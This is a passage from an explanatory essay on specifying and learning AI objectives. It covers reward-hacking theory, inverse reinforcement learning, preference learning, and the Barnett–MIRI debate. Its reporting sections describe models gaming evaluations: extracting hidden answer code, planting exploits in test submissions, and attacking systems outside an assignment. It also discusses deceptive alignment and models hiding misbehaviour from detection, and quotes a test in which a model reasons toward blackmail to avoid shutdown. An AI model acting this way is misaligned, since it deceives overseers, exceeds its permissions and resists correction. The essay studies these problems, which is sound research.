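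The argument is simplest for a robot that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Such a robot can mix the best and worst policies, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any policy π is exactly as good as the mixture with some λ = α by the true reward, and the mixture with some λ = β by the proxy. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically. The same conclusion holds for robots that cannot remember a coin toss, but the proof is longer.

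If the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, some useful, unhackable proxy always exists. Restricting it to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy does not ensure this, and neither does requiring it to act almost without randomness. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies, limit the optimisation, or avoid optimising a reward altogether.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because "hackable" means only that hacking is possible. A proxy is hackable even if the only two policies it misranks differ trivially, or if no training process would ever find them. The definition also covers proxies that undervalue good behaviour, as well as those that overvalue bad behaviour. A dishwashing reward is hackable because it would give a low score to a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, though Skalse and colleagues point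 out that a robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what people worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. If the 25 queue hours are the base, ending at 100 counts as hacking, because the true reward is 10 rather than 13.66. Ending at 64, where the 36-hour rule stops the assistant, does not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is weaker than perfect agreement with the true reward, but it would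 probably still be useful to a hospital.

### Stopping in time

Optimising a wrong proxy doesn't always lead to a decline in the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The researchers drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, some similar and some very different, and then optimised the proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its earlier peak. This figure isn't an estimate of how often real systems go wrong, because real designers don't choose rewards at random.

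They also explain the decline geometrically. Each policy can be pictured as a point in a field with straight walls, its position set by how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward increases fastest in a fixed direction across the field. Suppose that direction is north for the proxy and north-west for the true reward. Walking north then improves both, until the agent reaches a wall that runs 20 degrees north of east. Following the wall still raises the proxy reward by 0.34 per metre, but it lowers the true reward by 0.42 per metre because it leads away from the north-west.

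The slower gain in the proxy is a warning that the agent may need to stop. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, when the designers know the two directions differ by at most an angle θ, the agent avoids any decline by stopping once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In this example θ is 45 degrees and the arrow has length 1, so the threshold is 0.71 and the agent stops at the wall.

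This rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They lost reward because the rule stops an agent when going further could reduce any possible true reward within the angle, even if it would increase the actual one. For example, if the true reward had pointed north-east, which is also 45 degrees from north, following the wall would have gained 0.91 per metre, but the rule would still have stopped the agent there. Designers also have to know θ. If they overestimate the proxy's accuracy, the rule may give no protection.

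### Rare but enormous errors

Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. When developers train language models against a reward learned from human ratings, they subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the trained model's outputs differ from the original model's. They hope the reward is fairly accurate close to the original model, even if it is badly wrong elsewhere.

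*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising an incomplete objective depends on how common extreme errors are. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. It is light-tailed if that probability falls at least exponentially fast.

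Suppose a trained model learns to give, once in every 100,000 replies, an answer whose proxy reward is too high by 1,000,000. This raises its average proxy reward by 10 and hardly changes what users get. If the original model's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, its chance of giving such an answer is about 10⁻¹⁸, and the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.0003. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 10. A KL penalty can therefore deter this behaviour when the error distribution has a light tail, but has little effect when the tail is heavy. With a heavy enough tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no divergence, and be no more useful than before.

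If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful.

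Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of pieces of text, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of random text gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Replacing 1% of replies with the best text they found would have added about 13 units of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence that the extreme case is not a problem for models of that kind, although they couldn't search all possible text and measured total scores rather than errors.

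Independence is much harder to defend, and according to Kwa and colleagues, real reward models seem to violate it. In earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, optimising for the scores of small reward models eventually lowered quality, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because the errors depended on true value. They give an example in which the true value of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers with true values between −1 and 1, they have errors with a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a middling answer with a lucky error than from an excellent answer. Selecting answers with ever higher scores will not raise their average true value above 1, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

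An omission creates this kind of dependence. In the staffing example, the hours that raise the proxy are taken from diagnosis, so beyond 50 the proxy's overestimate of a day's value grows as the day gets worse. The reassuring result for light tails therefore doesn't cover the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation without the independence assumption.

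Designers can also cap the reward, which removes extreme errors. But a capped reward is still an incomplete proxy. Kwa and colleagues note that a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Reward hacking in recent models

In 2016 the boat did no harm outside its game. Current models write software and run experiments, and reward hacking has become a practical problem, even for people who measure the models' abilities. In June 2026 the AI evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

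METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate depends heavily on what one does with those attempts:

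| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Passing tests is a proxy for being able to do the work, and the model's cheating made it nearly useless here. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

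The cheating also doesn't show that high scores are the model's goal in themselves. METR thinks the exact wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may come from unclear instructions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

More than one model cheats. In a broader report on risks from AI agents, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigation found that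 the OpenAI agents involved in July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face had taken a strong interest in the scorer itself.

The scoring rule may have encouraged the cheating. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report, the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and one cheat in ten goes unnoticed. Cheating then scores 0.1 on average, while admitting failure scores 0. A penalty of more than about 0.11 for each detected cheat would make cheating score worse than honesty, since 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.11 is almost exactly zero. Knox considers the missing penalty only one probable cause. A penalty would also reward agents for cheating in ways that nobody detects.

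A model rewarded for cheating on some tasks can also start cheating on others. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber-security exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This suggests that fixing a faulty reward may not be enough once a model has trained on it.

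Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison by the AI security company Gray Swan. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, each had a rate of 4.1%. The rate was far higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, at 62.8%, and for Grok 4.7, which xAI makes, at 50.9%. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

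So training a capable model doesn't inevitably lead to frequent reward hacking, at least in these scenarios. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do, and Gray Swan's percentages aren't comparable with METR's results on other tasks. A low rate is also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and warned that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in later models could mean that they had learned to evade detection. METR thinks that distinguishing evasion from a real improvement in behaviour takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

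## Inferring values from what people do and choose

The hospital's managers couldn't list everything they care about, but their staff act on much of it every day. An experienced nurse sees the sickest patients first, lowers her voice when she asks about drugs, and never sends anyone away. An assistant that watched her might work out what matters to her. The designers would then not have to write the objective by hand, but they would have to specify assumptions about how a person's behaviour reflects what she wants.

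### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Russell and Andrew Ng published methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They preferred learning a reward to copying the policy because a reward carries over better to new situations.

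Suppose a nurse spends each minute either at the desk (D) or in the waiting room (W), and that she always goes to the waiting room and stays there. The assistant knows where each action leads and how much she discounts the future. For any candidate reward, it can work out what her policy is worth from each place:

V(W) = R(W) / (1 − γ)

V(D) = R(D) + γR(W) / (1 − γ)

Her policy is optimal if she could never do better by going to the other place, so V(W) must be at least V(D). Subtracting one line from the other reduces this to R(W) ≥ R(D). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives Ng and Russell's general condition for a policy that always takes action a₁. For every other action a,

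(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P_a₁ and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under actions a₁ and a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which in the example are V(W) and V(D).

Rewards of 1 for the waiting room and 0 for the desk satisfy the condition, but so do 7 and 5, −2 and −3, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell favoured those under which the observed actions beat the next best by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards, and those that are small and mostly zero. If the cap is 1, the preference for a wide margin alone gives the waiting room 1 and the desk −1, even though the nurse has done nothing to show that she dislikes the desk.

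This may not matter if the assistant only has to do the nurse's job under the same conditions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. It matters much more if the assistant has to make decisions the nurse never faced, because rewards that fit everything she has done equally well can favor different choices in new situations.

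Real nurses also make mistakes, so most current methods assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and a higher β means that the person picks the best action more reliably. Mistakes are informative under this model, because a nurse who often takes the second-best action presumably thinks it is nearly as good as the best one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much an assistant's inferences depend on assuming this model, known as Boltzmann rationality. If the assistant knows only that a person is learning, and that her average shortfall from the best policy will shrink to zero, it can infer her preferred action in each state but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If it can assume Boltzmann rationality,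 its error has an upper bound that depends on how often she visits each state.

Even unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person leave some ambiguity about their reward. If Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ doesn't change the person's behavior. In the discounted sum of rewards, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this *potential shaping* is the ambiguity that remains in very general settings, apart from changes that affect only situations the person never gets into. It is usually harmless because it doesn't change which policies are better than others.

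Economists call the wider difficulty the identification problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour depends jointly on people's rewards, their beliefs about what their actions lead to, and how much they discount the future. An observer who knows one of these can learn more about the others. In tennis, for instance, researchers could treat winning a game as worth 1 and losing as worth 0, and infer what professional servers believed about their serves. Researchers have no comparable score for what nurses in a hospital value.

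### One policy, opposite values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer about people's preferences without assuming that people are even roughly rational. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

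Suppose a nurse always sees a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained wrist. Three of the possible explanations are:

| Planner | Reward for chest pain first | Reward for sprain first | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Have the chest pain seen first |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Have the sprain seen first |
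| Indifferent: sees chest pain first whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for another year would not help. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because any of them can be paired with a planner that is indifferent to reward. An assistant that chose one and maximised it could fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

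When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest planner and reward are the pair with the shortest program. Turning the rational nurse into the anti-rational one only takes a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long. The program for the indifferent nurse needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Any program for a planner and reward that fit must also produce that behaviour, so the indifferent nurse's program is close to the shortest possible.

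Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to say which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. I think this is the weaker part of their argument, because the true explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest one that generates the person's behaviour. A similar argument would count against finding the laws of physics, because "everything happens as it happens" also fits the data. But even if the true explanation is the shortest, its mirror image is nearly as short, so simplicity gives almost no reason to think that the nurse wants her patients to recover.

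People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely, and that they could not have got these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. Designers could supply such assumptions too, and one line would be enough to rule out the anti-rational nurse. It would be harder to specify what the assistant should conclude when the nurse spends ten minutes talking to a lonely patient while the queue grows, because this could be a lapse or one of the things she values most.

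### How accurate the assumptions must be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue that fairly modest assumptions about human error may be enough. Let θ* be the numbers that define a person's true reward, θ̃ the inferred ones, and D the average KL divergence between how she acts and how the model expects her to act. They prove that

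E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where c is a positive constant. If designers halve D, they also halve the limit on the expected squared error, so work on better models of people would pay off.

The proof requires strong log-concavity, a condition on how choices respond to rewards. Hong and colleagues explain it with the example that if someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. In tests that included a moon-landing game with real players, they found that many natural biases satisfied the condition and that small errors in the model of human behaviour did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, without the condition, even small errors in the model can make the inferred reward very wrong. Their counterexample places the errors at exactly the actions the learner happened to see, which they think is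 unlikely in practice.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues also measure error by the numerical distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close by this measure, but an assistant that mistook one for the other would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

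*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which wrong assumptions still let a learner infer a reward with the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes people act optimally is guaranteed to infer such a reward only if that assumption is exactly right. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate some error, as long as the person's most likely action is always the best one. Neither learner is guaranteed to find the right optimal policies if it uses the wrong discount rate or is wrong about what actions lead to, although Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these to do little damage.

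That is not guaranteed, as Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can allow a reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one, because potential shaping cancels only at the right discount rate. Suppose the nurse values each minute in the waiting room at 1 and discounts at γ = 0.91, but the assistant assumes 0.90. It can set Φ at 1,000 for the waiting room and 0 for the desk, and still explain her behaviour perfectly. At her true discount rate, though, the shaping leaves a term of (0.90 − 0.91) × 1,000 = −10 for each move that ends in the waiting room. This outweighs the 1 she gets from being there, so an assistant maximising the inferred reward at her true rate would keep her at the desk.

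A learner that preferred small rewards would not choose a Φ of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, but designers would then have to be sure they hadn't excluded the true reward. The theorems show what a learner cannot guarantee, but they don't establish how often it would go badly wrong. Some errors are harmless. A learner that gets β wrong, and so misjudges how reliably people choose well, still ranks all policies correctly.

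Experiments suggest that misunderstanding a person's irrationality makes it far harder to infer her values than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew what kind of errors a simulated person made with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond her planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats her as having considered both, and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

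### Learning from comparisons

Instead of watching people work, designers can show them two results and ask which is better. This suits tasks that people can judge but not perform, and developers use it widely to train language models. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Developers use the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to describe how raters choose between two answers. They train a *reward model*, which assigns a score r to each answer, so that the raters' actual choices are as likely as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

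Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. A's best-fitting score is then ln(75/25) = 1.10 higher than B's. If B beats C by the same margin, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 90% of raters would prefer A to C. The formula can therefore rank answers that nobody has compared directly. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them.

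The gap of 1.10 measures how reliably raters choose A, but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose A is a short, friendly reply to a patient and B is a longer one that warns about a dangerous drug interaction. The 75 raters who chose A may prefer it slightly because it is easier to read, while the other 25 take the drug and badly need the warning. The gap would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent but still split 75 to 25. The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgement.

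Raters can judge only what they see. If one of two answers contains an invented dosage that looks plausible, a rater without medical training may choose it, and the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. The choice also doesn't record the rater's reason. An answer might have won because it was accurate, polite or short, and a single choice doesn't establish which of these qualities the model should reward in other answers. The reward model's scores are also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies once developers optimise them hard.

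Better assumptions about raters could correct some of this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studies a method that estimates β from people's feedback before inferring their rewards, instead of setting it to 1 for everyone. This helps to account for careless raters, but changing β would not lead the system to include the warning if most raters didn't think they needed it.

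### A written reward as evidence

Designers can combine writing an objective with inferring one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The paper gives the example of a robot that encounters a new type of terrain.

Suppose an author writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and gravel. Each step costs 1 point, and the reward says nothing about lava. Later, the robot finds that it can save four steps by crossing a strip of lava. If it takes the reward literally, crossing gains it 4 points, so it crosses. With inverse reward design, it instead asks which true rewards could have led the author to write this one:

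P(true | written, training) ∝ P(written | true, training) × P(true)

"Training" stands for the environment the reward's author was thinking about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes authors tend to pick rewards that produce good behaviour there. That environment had no lava, so an author who hated lava and one who didn't mind it would have been equally likely to write the same reward. The written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

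If the robot assigns a 10% chance to losing 100 points by crossing, then crossing is worth 4 − 10 = −6 on average, so it goes round. If it assigns a 2% chance, crossing is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and a robot that maximised only the average score would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to the bad possibilities, so the robot can still go round. They report that the approach can help reduce side effects and reward hacking.

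The hospital's assistant could reason in the same way. If the managers were thinking about rosters when they asked for shorter waits, their instruction is good evidence of what they want done with rosters, but almost no evidence about whether they would accept turning patients away. The assistant would then have a reason to ask before turning anyone away, which it would not have if it took the instruction literally.

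A cautious robot that avoids whatever its designer failed to mention will also avoid harmless things, such as a carpet. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes reducing uncertainty about the intended reward by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. The system then combines these rewards as evidence of what the designers want. For example, they could write one reward for driving in clear weather and another for driving in rain. But the method still depends on designers getting their rewards roughly right for the cases they considered. It would probably have helped little with OpenAI's racing boat, whose reward failed on the course it was meant for.

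### Preferences and values

An AI that inferred everyone's preferences perfectly might still pursue the wrong goal. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things that an AI could follow, including people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, their interests, and values. These can conflict. For example, a smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes, but smoking is against her interests, and she may be trying to quit.

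*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the basis of alignment should be standards that suit an AI's social role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than preferences. A good nurse, for example, doesn't give antibiotics to everyone who wants them, and her patients can accept the standard she works by even when it frustrates them. The paper criticises the view that an AI should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves as far as possible, or the combined preferences if it serves many people.

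An AI can also change what people prefer. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people have preferences at several levels and over different periods of time, and they form some of these preferences while interacting with the system. The hospital's assistant could satisfy more patients by treating them sooner or by getting them used to long waits, and a measure of satisfied preferences would not show which it had done.

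Defenders of preferences reply that the smoker's wish to quit is itself a preference, so an AI that counted only her purchases would leave out part of the evidence. An AI could also aim at what people would prefer if they were well informed and had time to reflect, which would deal with the patient who wants antibiotics for a cold. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that manipulation happens when an agent pushes people into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. Designers could test for this, but only if they had first identified that reward function.

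Relying on preferences also has a political advantage. Someone has to decide which standards suit an AI's role, and people disagree about values, so a designer who looks past what people say they want may impose his own views on them. This is a good reason to take preferences seriously as evidence, but it doesn't make them the final standard. Even the idealised version needs someone to decide what counts as being well informed and how much reflection is enough. Those decisions also involve normative assumptions, which watching the nurse for longer would not supply.

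## Whether understanding human values is enough

Language models have learned many of these normative assumptions from their training text. If someone asks one whether a hospital may shorten its average wait by sending difficult patients away, it will almost certainly say no and explain why. An assistant built on such a model would probably interpret "cut the average wait" much as a new employee would, so the managers wouldn't have to list everything they care about. That would solve much of the first problem, provided the assistant also acts on what it understands.

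### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 was evidence against earlier claims about how hard it is to specify human values. He was responding to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Barnett distinguished understanding human values from *value identification*, which means producing a function that judges how good any outcome is. A system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people intend rather than what they literally type. He concluded that people would soon be able to ask a successor about an outcome and use its answer as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary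 person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone had completely solved value identification.

A programmer could write such a function in a line or two, because it only has to query the model. One reply was that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks what is good is equally short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger would know nothing about the decision and would take far too long to answer, whereas an AI could consult a built-in model at every step.

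A more serious difficulty is that Barnett describes the function in two ways. Its judgements should match those of ordinary people, and an AI should be able to optimise it safely. A function can fit the first description well enough to answer questions and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose a model rates 999 in every 1,000 plans correctly, and an agent searches a million plans for the highest rating. About 1,000 of those plans have the wrong rating, and if one of them is a disaster with a top score, the agent may well choose it.

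### What the older texts claimed

Part of the dispute is about what MIRI's writers said before language models worked well. Barnett quotes them at length, and several passages support him. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

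Other passages that Barnett quotes support his critics. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger described a superintelligence that comes to understand human values fully but still acts on the flawed goal its programmers originally gave it. MIRI's 2017 research agenda states that designers must build a system to pursue the intended goals, not just work out what they are. The agenda compares this with people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives. But it also says that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible "even for simple tasks", and recommends that systems learn them instead.

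The older texts treat specifying values and getting a system to pursue them as separate difficulties. Barnett is right that MIRI's writers expected specifying values to be hard. MIRI's writers are also right that they never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Barnett agrees, and put a warning at the top of his post asking readers not to think otherwise.

MIRI's writers were wrong about the order in which AI would gain its abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, no machine could help people specify their values until it was nearly too late to use the help. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans in general scientific ability.

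Bensinger defends the broom example on different grounds. He says it was meant to show that nobody could write down a simple formal description of an optimiser that fills a cauldron without large side effects. GPT-4 doesn't supply that description. But developers might not need one if they can get the behaviour another way, and Bensinger accepts that a messy method counts if it works. He doubts that current methods will work for much more capable systems.

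### Knowing and caring

As Soares remembers it, people always expected an AI to read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know about value. He says "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky likewise distinguishes getting human values into an AI's predictions from getting them into its preferences. He thinks complexity matters because developers have no reliable way to put even a simple goal into an AI's preferences, and a complicated goal gives them more to get wrong. On this view, better prediction of human values does essentially nothing to solve that problem.

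Bensinger explains why preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry makes predictions that fail, and correcting those beliefs tends to improve its reasoning about other things. But an AI can be just as good at chemistry without valuing human welfare, so such corrections need not change its values.

One objection is that developers can supply the missing correction. They can penalise a cruel reply during training as easily as a wrong prediction, and they can give more detailed feedback as the system improves. Once a model has learned to be honest, for instance, they can penalise it for telling a frightened patient the truth too bluntly. But this feedback depends on what the system does. An AI with an unrelated goal could earn the same rewards as an AI that cared about patients if it behaved well throughout training because it expected to further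 its own goal later. Researchers call this behaviour deceptive alignment.

Better knowledge also makes rival goals easier to learn. Suppose training weights each goal by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the number of extra bits needed to describe the goal, given what the model already knows. If human values take 40 bits and a rival goal that earns equal reward takes 30, training favours the rival by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A model that knows more about the world might need only 20 bits for human values and 10 for the rival, but the odds would be the same. They improve only if the gap shrinks. If human values took 15 bits and the rival took 10, the odds would fall to 32 to 1. Real training doesn't follow so neat a rule, and nobody knows the true figures, but a short description of human values is reassuring only if it is short compared with the descriptions of rival goals.

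None of this shows that current models lack good values. Researchers can't yet simply inspect a network and list its goals, so claiming either that a model wants to help or that it only predicts what a good assistant would do requires evidence. Caring, in the sense used here, doesn't require feelings. An assistant cares about patients if their welfare reliably affects what it does, even when nobody is checking and another goal conflicts with it.

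An AI's motives might not have to resemble human ones to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AIs with strange motives to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but may still be reliable enough to use. However, it warns that relying on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking control over people is extremely dangerous.

### The cure for cancer

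Russell gave an example in 2019 of how understanding a goal might prevent a disaster. He imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

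The philosopher David Thorstad, who quotes this passage in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked if it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad argues that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal, and that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would need its goals expressed as crude formulas.

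The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't read the request literally, because it proposed acceptable research even though Thorstad's first question didn't mention harm to patients. The exchange is much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could act. Thorstad's second question described the harmful plan, whereas Russell's system finds a plan that nobody thought to forbid. GPT-4o also had no laboratory and no reward for a faster cure, so it gave up nothing by refusing.

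GPT-4o also didn't have curing cancer as its sole aim, even though the prompt told it to suppose so. OpenAI had already trained it to be helpful and avoid harm, and the goal in the prompt was an input to the trained model. In Russell's example, by contrast, curing cancer is the system's entire objective. This difference counts in favour of the way developers now build assistants, since a user's careless sentence doesn't become the assistant's entire objective. But it also means that safety depends on what the training produced, which a conversation only partly tests.

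Some models have recognised that an action might be wrong and done it anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning from one of Anthropic's fictional tests, in which a model about to be shut down can blackmail the man responsible over his affair. The model noted that using the affair as leverage could be considered blackmail and called it an ethical grey area, then reasoned that its main directive was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do once shut down. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice, but ignorance of the norm against blackmail is not a plausible explanation here.

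### Goal misgeneralisation

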